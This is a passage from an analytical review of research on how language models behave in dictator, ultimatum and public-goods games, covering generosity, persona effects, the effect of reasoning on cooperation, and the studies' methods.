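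The vector transferred from one problem to another, so it captured something more general than the vocabulary of currency trading. But the researchers built it by explicitly prompting for fairness or self-interest, so it may work much like an added instruction and may not be what produces the models' usual generosity. Finding the internal causes of that generosity requires other experiments.

### Waiting for a better job

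Cook and colleagues used the economist John McCall's 1970 job-search model to test whether preferences were equally clear in a more complicated problem. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer at a random wage. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse it and wait for another. The worker also has a fixed chance of dying each day.

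A patient worker holds out for a higher wage. The discount factor δ measures patience as the value today of a dollar received next period. Accepting a wage of $100 a day is worth 100/(1 − δ), which is $500 at δ = 0.8 and $125 at δ = 0.2. The researchers could calculate a model's δ from the lowest wage it accepts.

Many models didn't have a clear lowest wage they would accept. Gemma 3 nearly always did, but Mistral v0.3 accepted almost every offer, and the two Phi 4 reasoning models were less consistent than the ordinary Phi 4. Nearly all models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit they were already receiving, which is a mistake at any level of patience.

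Where the researchers could calculate δ, the averages mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Under the same description, nearly every model had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. The wording also mattered, and Mistral Small 3.1's estimate was 0.46 higher when the prompt described a job search rather than the sale of a financial asset. Personas had almost no effect, and steering worked for Phi 4 but not for Gemma 3.

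The paper treats δ as a measure of impatience, but the model's instructions in the job prompt are to maximize its lifetime income. Under that goal, the only reason to prefer money today is the stated risk of dying. A low δ is therefore more likely to reflect poor calculation than impatience. Such errors are harder to detect in the dictator game, because a model can write 0.5 without calculating anything.

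### Are models more generous than people?

A study of ten American, Chinese and Russian models in the *Journal of the New Economic Association* reached a similar conclusion about generosity. According to Rambler's *Нейросети оказались «альтруистичнее» людей в финансовых вопросах*, a Russian news report, researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Perm found that the models gave 41% to 68% more than people did. If people give 28.3% of the sum, as in Engel's meta-analysis, the models gave about 40% to 48%. When the rules allowed the models to take money from the other player, they did so 29% less often than people, and took less when they did.

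The press accounts mostly identify the models by brand, so it is unclear which versions the result applies to. Российская газета's *Нейросети значительно охотнее человека готовы помочь с финансами* (2026) quotes the project's leader, Petr Parshakov, who cautions that the models have no preferences, emotions or motivation of their own and reproduce behavior found in their training texts.

The size of the difference depends heavily on which human experiment is used for comparison. In *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора*, a study of gender differences, Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues (2026) gave $10 to personas played by GPT-5, Grok-4 and three other models. Male personas gave an average of $3.57 and female personas $4.18. In the human comparison, a 1998 experiment, men gave an average of only $0.82 and women $1.60. The male personas therefore gave more than four times as much as the men,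 although their gifts seem no larger than those in the ten-model study.

The two studies also rank individual models differently. Qwen was among the most generous in the ten-model study and among the least generous in the gender study, while Grok moved from the group closest to people to the most generous. The studies may have used different versions, and the gender study used personas, so neither ranking reliably describes a company's models in general.

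Some models give less than people do. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten leading models with people across different sums. Four models were consistently more generous than people and two were consistently less generous. Whether the other four gave more or less than people depended on the sum.

Models may also overestimate how generous people are. *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) tested models' predictions of human choices in dictator games and found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism. A model that gives half because it predicts that most people would do so could be wrong about people rather than expressing a preference. This is especially likely when the prompt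 gives it a human persona.

### Personas, friends and the option to take

*Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) gave models much more varied instructions. The experiment used 2024 models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3 families, along with GPT-4o. In each trial, Ma assigned the model a random persona with nine demographic traits and one of 16 personality types. Both players started with the same amount of money, and the model received an extra $10 to $100, which it could share. The recipient was a friend, a stranger the model would meet afterwards, or a stranger it would never meet.

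Most models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half of the extra money. In Engel's data, about 36% of people gave nothing and 17% gave half, while the other gifts were spread more widely. The models fit Fehr and Schmidt's formula better than people do in one respect, since nothing and half are the only gifts it normally allows. But the models could produce the same pattern by favoring two common round answers, without any concern about inequality.

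Personas rarely affected models the way the corresponding traits affect people. Llama 3.1 405B, the most human-like model, matched the direction of the human findings on 10 of 14 factors, while GPT-4o matched only 2. A higher household income made Llama and Gemma personas more generous but Phi and Qwen personas less so. Ma concludes that a human-like identity doesn't produce human-like behavior. GPT-4o's result could equally be a sign that the model's own tendencies are stable, because its gifts didn't vary significantly with any of the personality types.

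The models responded more similarly to changes in the situation than to changes in persona. Eight of ten gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards, and most gave more to friends. This supports the view that models respond to features that would matter to a fair person. With the yen prompts, however, friendship made almost no difference.

Most models also transferred less when the rules let them take money. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, players who give half should still do so, because equal payoffs remain best for them, while players who would otherwise give nothing should take as much as they can. The lower average could therefore come from the less generous trials alone, or from models treating the option to take as a hint about what is acceptable. People also give less when they can take, so this reaction alone doesn't count against the models.

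Ma's results exclude trials in which the model miscalculated the payoffs. Llama 3.1 70B calculated them correctly in 96% of trials, but Qwen2.5-7B did so in only 5%, so its results describe a small and possibly unusual fraction of its answers.

Instructions unrelated to personality can also change the split. *Benevolent Dictators?* compared different system prompts and found a strong tendency toward fair splits, but also a significant effect of the system prompt. A commercial chatbot may therefore divide money differently from the same model run without the chatbot's system prompt.

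### Dividing goods among other people

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) had models divide goods among other people and receive nothing themselves. The models rarely chose the most equal allocation. This doesn't contradict the evidence for inequality aversion, because the task can't measure the weights a and b, which describe how a player trades off its own money against a gap in payoffs.

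An equal allocation can also waste more value when people value goods differently. Suppose Ann values three goods at 50, 30 and 20, and Ben values them at 50, 0 and 50. Giving Ann the first good and Ben the other two gives each of them a total of 50. Moving the second good to Ann raises her total to 80 and leaves Ben's at 50. Someone who prefers this unequal allocation might still split $100 equally, because an equal split wastes nothing in the dictator game.

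The most equal allocation is also harder to find than half of $100. Some of the models Hosseini and Khanna tested chose very differently when they picked from a list of allocations instead of constructing one, so the difficulty of the task may account for part of the result. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, but they count against the broader claim that models try to minimize inequality wherever they find it.

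## The ultimatum game: what models offer and what they accept

In the ultimatum game, the responder can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing, so even a proposer who cares only about money has a reason to share. A model has no such financial reason to share in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse.

Suppose a proposer doesn't know what the responder will accept, but thinks the smallest acceptable share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50%. An offer of a share s, up to one half, then succeeds with probability 2s and leaves the proposer with 1 − s. The expected payoff, as a share of the pot, is

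2s(1 − s).

The proposer's expected share of the pot is 32% for an offer of 20%, 48% for an offer of 40%, and 50% for an offer of half. Every responder accepts half, so offering more only reduces the proposer's share. A selfish proposer with this belief about responders would therefore offer half, as a fair-minded one would.

The offer that earns a proposer the most depends on what the proposer believes about the smallest share responders will accept. If responders accept anything, the best offer is the smallest amount possible. If their minimums are spread evenly from zero to 30%, it is 30%, and if they are spread evenly from zero to 100%, it is still only half. An offer above half therefore needs another explanation, such as concern for the other player, a belief that most responders insist on more than half, or a mistake. Inequality aversion doesn't explain it, because Fehr and Schmidt's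 formula gives a proposer no reason to keep less than the responder.

### Six models in both roles

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play as both proposer and responder. They ran five on an ordinary laptop and reached the sixth, GPT-5 mini, through OpenAI's interface. Some prompts gave the model its own money, and in others a user asked for advice on dividing the user's own money. In both cases, the other player was either a person or another AI. As responder, the model named the lowest share it would accept, or that the user should accept.

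The pot was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The researchers first ran each combination 100 times, each time in a fresh session, then settled on 50 because the answers hardly varied. They discarded answers that were incomplete or whose amounts didn't add up. This left 597 to 1,600 answers per model and role, so the averages may not weight the pairings equally for every model. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points each share changed when the pot grew tenfold.

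| Model | Average offer | Average minimum | Offer, per tenfold pot | Minimum, per tenfold pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | +5.7 | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | −5.1 | −6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | −9.3 | +2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | −5.5 | No clear change |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | −13.2 | −4.9 |

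The minimum offers that models accept are easier to interpret than the offers they make, because self-interest can't explain a refusal in a game played once. GPT-5 mini accepted almost any offer, while Mistral required nearly half. Mistral may still be reporting what people usually consider fair, because it loses nothing by naming a high number.

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns of response. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model plays as if to maximize its payoff, offering very little and accepting even very low offers. In "human mode", it offers a nearly equal split and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", it offers well over half.

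One model can show several of these patterns. In the paper's most detailed regression, DeepSeek playing for itself offered a person half the pot whatever its size, but offered another AI an estimated 54% of $10 and only 6% of $10,000. The size of the pot and the pairing together explained 84% to 94% of the variation in offers for four of the models, but 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral.

### Larger pots

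Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the pot grew, as people tend to do. Araujo and Uhlig interpret the decline as a move toward payoff-maximizing play. Gemma offered a larger share as the pot grew, and the share GPT-5 mini offered hardly changed.

The share a model offers can fall as the pot grows even if the model doesn't take the stakes into account. When Llama 3.3 70B advised a person facing an AI, its estimated offer was 7.4% of a $10 pot and fell by 3.1 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the pot. A model that recommended exactly $1 every time would produce the same two figures. One dollar is 10% of $10, 1% of $100, 0.1% of $1,000 and 0.01% of $10,000, and the best-fitting straight line through those four shares starts at 7.4% and falls by 3.1 points per step. If Llama did this, its offers stayed at the same small amount and didn't become more selfish as the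 pot grew.

### Playing for itself and advising a person

Llama 3.3 70B also showed the largest difference between acting for itself and advising someone. In the regression that treats each influence separately, it offered another AI 91.6% of a $10 pot when the money was its own, and advised a user to offer about 20%. In the regression that lets the influences interact, the figures are 92% and 7%. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.2 3B also recommended smaller offers than they made for themselves, by 5 to 13 percentage points on average. Gemma and Mistral showed no clear difference.

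Such a gap could be sensible. A model has no use for money, so it loses nothing by giving away an imaginary $10 of its own, whereas a user who asks for help presumably wants to keep some. In the dictator experiment of Cook and colleagues, the adviser prompt said that the player wanted as many points as possible. The prompts here stated no goal, so these models must have supplied one themselves. This account doesn't fit Llama 3.2 3B, which is estimated to advise a user facing an AI to hand over the entire $10.

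The wording may also have contributed to the most extreme offers. The prompts describe a player who has $10 "to distribute" between two parties, and the answer form has one field for the amount to keep and another for the amount to distribute. A model that entered 10 in the second field may have meant the whole pot rather than the other player's share. But Llama 3.3 70B entered low figures in response to the advice prompts, which contain the same word. A misreading could therefore explain the difference only if the model read the word differently depending on whose money it was.

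Offers also depended on whether the recipient was a person or an AI. Four models offered a person 7 to 27 percentage points more than they offered an AI, while Gemma offered a person 24 points less.

### Offers the same model would refuse

Offers and minimum acceptable offers can be compared directly because the experiment used the same four pairings for both roles. DeepSeek advised a person facing an AI to offer 10%, whatever the size of the pot. When it played an AI receiving a person's offer, its estimated minimum acceptable share was above 10% at every stake, including 27% at $10 and 13% at $10,000.

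Gemma's answers conflict even more sharply at $10. If two people played each other and both followed Gemma's answers, the estimates imply that the proposer would offer almost nothing and the responder would refuse anything below about 35%, so both would leave without any money. The conflict may be limited to the smallest pot, because a minimum acceptable offer of 50% at $10 and 1% at every larger stake would produce exactly the coefficients in the paper.

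This incoherence differs from a GARP violation. Each role's behavior is defensible alone, since a selfish proposer who expects no resistance offers almost nothing, and a responder who hates unfair treatment refuses low offers. The two conflict when combined because a proposer's choice depends on a prediction about the responder as well as on its own preferences. When one model advises both sides of the same game, at least one side acts on a wrong prediction about the other. A budget-choice task can't detect this because it doesn't require predicting another player's behavior.

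### How much money the models gave up

To test whether the models were trying to maximize payoffs, Araujo and Uhlig calculated how much each proposer gave up. The best possible payoff is the pot minus the smallest amount the responder would accept. The forgone share is

(best possible payoff − payoff from the actual offer) / best possible payoff.

For AI responders, the researchers set the minimum acceptable offer at the model's own average minimum in the same situation. For human responders, they assumed a minimum of 25% of the pot. With a pot of $10, the best payoff against a person is then $7.50. An equal split earns $5, a third less than the best payoff. An offer of 20% earns nothing because the responder refuses it.

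By this measure, the five models with an estimate gave up between 60% (GPT-5 mini) and 97% (Llama 3.3 70B) when playing for themselves against a person. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models clearly do not seek to maximize expected payoffs.

The measure is harsher than that conclusion requires. The loss jumps from zero to 100% when an offer falls just below the assumed minimum, so an offer that is slightly too greedy scores worse than an equal split. GPT-5 mini came closest to payoff-maximizing play, yet its advice to people facing an AI has a measured loss of 96%. Its average offer in that situation was around 1%, so generosity can't explain the loss. Most of its offers must have been counted as refused because they were slightly below the average minimum, which was itself under 1%.

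The calculation also treats the human minimum as known. In the example at the start of this section, the minimums average 25%, but half the responders would refuse an offer of 25%. That offer would earn the proposer 37.5% of the pot on average, compared with 50% for an equal split. A proposer who offers half may therefore be maximizing expected payoff, even though by this measure it gives up a third. Offers well above half are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, because only very demanding responders would justify them.

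People may also demand more from a machine than from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which participants raised the minimum they would accept when a language model made the offer. If people do demand more, 25% is too low for the cases in which the AI plays for itself.

### Generosity or fear of refusal

Many of the models' written rationales for very generous offers describe the extra money as insurance against refusal. Mistral gave this reason when it advised a person playing against an AI to keep $1 and offer $9. In a revised version of their paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Araujo and Uhlig report that the "altruistic" offers reflect the risk of being refused.

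On that reading, these offers would be a poorly executed selfish strategy, and "altruistic" is the wrong name for them. Offering 90% makes little sense as a way to avoid rejection when Mistral itself, as responder, asked for about 47%. But the researchers caution that a rationale is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Some of the rationales also contain errors, such as calling the game zero-sum or recommending tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a one-round game.

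Araujo and Uhlig suggest that human-feedback training makes models too polite to bargain well. They didn't test this, which would require comparing the same model before and after such training. Five of their six models were trained to follow instructions, and those five include both the least and the most generous. So this general kind of training doesn't determine how much a model offers, though differences in how each company does it might.

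In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu (2026) replicated the study with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro and found much less variety. All five offered between 30% and 47%, within the usual human range, and none showed the extreme patterns. They offered 4 to 25 percentage points more to a person than to an AI. The minimum offers they would accept fell as the pot grew, but by Gu's calculation they still gave up 25% to 63% of the feasible payoff.

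Gu's models also set a minimum acceptable offer 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a person than when they played for themselves. The proposer doesn't see the minimum before making an offer, so a higher one can't bring a better offer. It can only lead to more refusals, which lose the client money. It does help a client who would rather have nothing than accept an insulting share.

Gu attributes the human-like results to successive rounds of human-feedback training, which supposedly lead models to behave as if they were human. This too is an interpretation, because the two experiments used different models, and consumer products differ from small models run on a laptop in size and standing instructions as well as training.

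### The same division with and without a possible refusal

Comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game separates strategy from generosity more directly, because the games differ only in whether the other player can refuse. A proposer who gives 40% in both games isn't responding to the threat of refusal. One who gives nothing in the dictator game and 40% in the ultimatum game is sharing only to get the offer accepted. Neither motive easily explains offering less when the other player can refuse, because the risk of refusal is only a reason to offer more.

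Polachek and colleagues made this comparison with ten models, collecting the data between February 2025 and January 2026. The pot ranged from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees, and each model answered 150 times in every condition. The table shows the average share given, weighting the five pot sizes equally.

| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
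| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

Two of the model names are uncertain because the paper's list of technical identifiers gives GPT-5 for the model the paper calls GPT-5.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 for the one it calls Opus 4.1.

The first five models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the game where the other player could not refuse, except that GPT-3.5 Turbo offered less with the largest pot. Opus gave almost nothing when the other player could not refuse, so most of its ultimatum offer looks strategic. GPT-5.1 gave a third of the pot without the threat of refusal, and the threat added about 11 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the other five models failed to grasp the strategic difference between the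 games.

Another possible explanation for GPT-4's drop from 49% to 22% is that the ultimatum prompt makes a stronger case for a low offer than the dictator prompt does. Polachek and colleagues took their wording from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, who had designed it to draw low offers so that they could study how responders reacted. It tells the proposer that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so offering the minimum will earn the most. The ultimatum prompt gives this argument at length, while the dictator prompt has only a two-sentence version. To rule this explanation out, the researchers would have to remove the recommendation from both prompts.

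DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows how the recommendation can conflict with what a model learned in training. The prompt never names the game, but in two published examples the reasoning identified it as the ultimatum game and included the fact that people often refuse offers below 20%. It also mentioned that the instructions favoured the minimum and that the model was supposed to answer like a human. In the longer example, the reasoning alternated between offers of 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees out of 20 before the model chose 5. Its most common offer across the experiment, however, was 1 rupee.

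### A human benchmark with its own nudge

The wording also affects the comparison with people. Andersen and colleagues ran their experiment in villages in Northeast India, using instructions that recommended the minimum offer. Offers fell from 24% of 20 rupees to 17% of 200, 14% of 2,000 and 12% of 20,000, the last pot being worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. These offers are far below the 40% average of earlier experiments, probably in part because of the wording. Models that count as more generous than people in this study are being compared with these low offers. The 12% figure also comes from only 24 proposers.

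Only Gemini 1.5 Pro reproduced the steady decline, lowering its share at every step from 6% to nothing. The other models' shares rose and fell in ways that no attitude to money would explain. In the dictator game, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees in every reply, but 20% of 2,000 rupees. GPT-5.1 gave 46% of the smallest pot, 13% of 2,000 rupees and 47% of the largest. Particular numbers may trigger particular answers, much as Llama 3.3 70B may have settled on one dollar.

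Half of the prompts stated that the player already had 493 rupees, which lowered the ultimatum offers of GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 by about 15 percentage points. The people in the 2011 experiment had earned such sums in an earlier task, but the money had no significant effect on them. The models' lower offers aren't irrational, since a richer proposer can better afford a refusal.

The researchers also added the sentence "Respond as if you are human" near the end of the ultimatum prompt, which already opened with a nearly identical instruction. The repetition raised the estimated offer by 30 points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 points for Opus 4.1, and lowered it by 7 points for Sonnet 4.5, which then offered 30% in all 1,500 replies. Such large shifts are a reason to treat these models' offers as answers to a particular prompt rather than measurements of their generosity. The offers of GPT-5.1 and GPT-3.5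 Turbo barely changed.

### What people expect from a model acting for them

Whether a low offer or an equal split makes a model a good delegate depends on what people want from it. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people, from representative samples of the United Kingdom and the United States, to judge the behavior of either a person or a language model deciding on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for predicting the most common rating, so their answers reflect shared expectations more than private opinions.

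In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated how appropriate each of the eleven whole-pound divisions of £10 was in the dictator game. The equal split got the highest average rating whether a person or a model made the decision. But for the eight divisions from giving nothing to giving £7, participants rated the choice as less appropriate when a model made it. The largest gap, for giving £4, was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, about a third of the distance between two neighbouring answers.

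The equal split lost nearly as much, 0.20. An equal split isn't stingy, so part of the disapproval concerns the delegation itself. Stinginess also mattered, because the drop was larger on average for divisions that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it would be to refuse various offers in the ultimatum game. They considered refusing a low offer about equally appropriate whether it came from a model or a person, but refusing an offer above half more appropriate when it came from a model. They also didn't object to a model refusing an offer on a person's behalf. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be stingy when it alone decides, or too generous with its client's money.

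The second half of that conclusion is less certain. If a model offers $8 out of $10, a refusal takes away the $2 its client would have kept, so someone concerned about the client's money would want the responder to accept. The ratings may reflect disapproval of a strange offer, or a suspicion that the model has made an error. They also measure what people think is appropriate rather than what they do. In a 2025 repeated-game experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, people refused low offers more often when they came from an AI than when they came from a person, and refused generous offers less often.

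By the standard these participants applied in the dictator game, a model that recommends an equal split is a better delegate than one that keeps as much as possible, but the person delegating may disagree. Research on self-driving cars, which Niszczota and Antoniou cite, found that people approved of a car that would sacrifice its driver to save more lives, but didn't want to own one. A client may likewise want a tougher bargainer than they would approve of someone else using. Araujo and Uhlig didn't specify in their prompts which kind the client wanted, so either a low offer or an equal split could have been good advice.

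## The public-goods game: whether reasoning makes models contribute less

Players divide a fixed sum in the dictator and ultimatum games, but in the public-goods game their choices also determine how much money there is to divide. Suppose four players have 20 points each and choose how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each contributed point returns 0.4 points to every player. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 points. If nobody contributes, each ends with 20. If one player free rides by keeping all 20 points while the others contribute theirs, the free rider ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 points and each contributor ends with 24.

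A player who contributes 20 points gets only 8 of them back, so a payoff-maximizing player contributes nothing. Two papers from 2025 reported that models trained to reason are much more likely to play this way than ordinary models.

Models that answer without long reasoning often contribute more steadily than people do. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran this game for ten rounds with small open-weight models. People typically start by contributing about half their points and end at around 15%. Of the eleven models with complete results, eight also started near half, but seven of the eleven contributed more at the end than at the start, and three contributed the same. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell, from 15% to zero.

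### Four pairs of models

Li and Shirado (2025) compared an ordinary model with a reasoning model from each of four companies in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In their one-round public-goods game, four players start with 100 points each and contribute either all or none of them, and the experimenter doubles the pot. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double. Each model played each game 100 times. The table shows how often each model cooperated in these games and the average share it gave in the dictator game.

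| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Public-goods game | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% / 20% | 95% / 16% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 2% | 96% / 3% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 23% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99% / 93% | 100% / 96% | 41% / 32% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning, while Claude nearly always cooperated even with it. Claude is also the only model in which Li and Shirado switched reasoning on and off. The other comparisons are between separate models that they assume share the same foundations, so some of the 76-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 may come from other differences in training.

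To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers also tested GPT-4o with and without it. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly. When they required it to write five or six reasoning steps first, the rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. In a separate test, they told GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and respond again, which reduced contributions by 57.7%.

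A request to reconsider can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Since nearly all of GPT-4o's first answers were to contribute, any tendency to change its answer would have lowered the contribution rate. The result with 15 steps is harder to explain by uncertainty alone, because a model choosing at random would still contribute half the time. Repeating the reflection test in a game where the model's first answer is usually selfish would show whether reflection leads the model to keep its points or just to change its answer.

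The order of the options may also affect the results. The published prompts always list contributing as Option A and keeping as Option B, so a bias toward the first option could look like generosity, and reasoning might weaken that bias. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1. But option order can't explain all of Li and Shirado's results, because the reasoning models also gave less in the dictator game, which has no lettered options.

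### Paying to punish

Li and Shirado used three more games to test whether models would give up some of their own payoff to penalize unfair or uncooperative behaviour. In the ultimatum game, the model named the smallest offer it would accept. In the second game, the model had given points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In the third, the model could give up 6 points to penalize someone who had taken points from a third player.

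The effect of reasoning on costly punishment varied by developer. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less than their ordinary counterparts. When the victim was a third player, for instance, GPT-4o punished 98% of the time and o1 59%. But DeepSeek-R1's minimum acceptable offer was 22% of the pot, compared with 10% for V3. R1 also paid in all 100 trials to punish the player who had harmed someone else, although it never contributed to the public good. Claude's results were mixed.

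### Groups that mix GPT-4o and o1

The researchers then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four, in every possible combination, for ten rounds, without telling the models how many rounds there would be. All-GPT-4o groups almost always contributed, while all-o1 groups contributed about 20% of the time. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on and o1 contributed more. Groups with two of each model contributed 57.5% of the time at the start and less than 50% by the end.

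In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, but groups with more o1 players earned less. Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 points for all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for all-o1 groups. These figures fit a group's combined gain over the points it was given, which is 400 per round when all four players contribute. They can't be individual totals, because each player would finish with 1,000 points if nobody contributed in any of the ten rounds. If that is what they measure, each GPT-4o player took home about 1,980 points and each o1 player about 1,190, a much smaller gap than the fivefold difference between the reported figures.

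### Choosing a group with punishment

People can sustain cooperation better when they can punish free riders. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which players choose whether to join a group that allows this. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, each in three stages:

1. Each player joins either a group with sanctions or a group without them.
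2. Each player contributes between 0 and 20 tokens to its own group's pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and shares among that group's members.
3. Members of the group with sanctions see what the others contributed and can spend up to 20 additional tokens on them. A token spent on a reward adds one to the recipient's payoff, and a token spent on punishment removes three.

Each player earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes. Punishment creates a second temptation to free-ride, because the whole group benefits from it but only the punisher pays for it.

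The researchers sorted the models into four types by how their contributions changed over the rounds. In the table, a player is free-riding in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Joined group with sanctions | Free-riding | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
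| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | No change |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | No change |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | Increasingly defecting |

All four ordinary models sustained cooperation, but none of the reasoning models did so reliably. Llama's average contribution was close to the 18.3 tokens that people averaged in the 2006 experiment. However, people used punishment more than rewards, whereas every model used rewards more.

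The results for o3-mini complicate the claim that more reasoning means less cooperation, because its average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning effort. But at high effort its players earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens between players, so punishment must have caused the loss. The o3-mini and o1-preview results each come from a single run because both models were expensive to test.

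DeepSeek-V3 never free-rode in this experiment but contributed only 23% of the time in Li and Shirado's, so how often it contributes depends heavily on the version of the game. The ordinary models in this experiment also had to write a rationale with every decision, so putting reasons into words doesn't by itself make a model stop contributing.

### Later models and contrary results

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which had 25 models play ten cooperation games, including three public-goods games. Extended thinking barely changed the average cooperation rate, which went from 39.8% to 39.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% compared with 31.0%), the opposite of what Li and Shirado had found.

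These averages differ from single-round choices because the games were repeated and some opponents followed fixed strategies, such as always defecting. A model's rate therefore depends partly on how it responds to defection. R1 cooperated more than V3 overall because it cooperated more often after an opponent defected (23% of the time, compared with 9% for V3). After an opponent cooperated, R1 cooperated slightly less than V3. The ordinary models also usually wrote some visible reasoning before they chose, so Affonso compared models that did some reasoning with models that did more.

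Cooperation depended more on which company made the model than on whether thinking was turned on. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. GPT-5 Mini also made the lowest offers of the six models in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum experiment. Affonso lists both GPT-5 models as having no thinking mode, but OpenAI designed them to reason before answering, so their low scores are not evidence against a link between reasoning and low cooperation.

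In *The Memory Curse* (2026), strong models such as Llama 3.3 70B often kept cooperating 100% of the time in the public-goods game, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. Reasoning reduced Llama's cooperation most in a trust game, where one player sends money and relies on the other to return some. There, it cooperated 93 percentage points less with reasoning than without.

An instruction to reason step by step had an even larger effect on a small model, Qwen3-8B, lowering its cooperation in Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points. But this model probably wasn't weighing the payoffs to begin with, since it accepted offers of 10 points in a version of the ultimatum game where refusing paid 40.

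*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6. The partner's strategy influenced these reasoning models more than it influenced older models without reasoning. The reasoning models also cooperated every time in a harmony game, in which each player earns most by cooperating whatever the other does. The older models didn't always cooperate in that game, which suggests they misunderstood the payoffs.

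None of these later experiments repeats Li and Shirado's one-round public-goods game with the leading models of 2026. The large drops in contributions reported in 2025 are therefore well documented for particular models, but they don't establish that reasoning generally makes models contribute less.

### Selfishness, game theory or an assumed goal

A reasoning model that keeps its points may have a selfish preference, may be applying the standard analysis of a game it recognizes, or may be treating the points as a score it is supposed to maximize. All three explanations predict the same choice in an ordinary public-goods game, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

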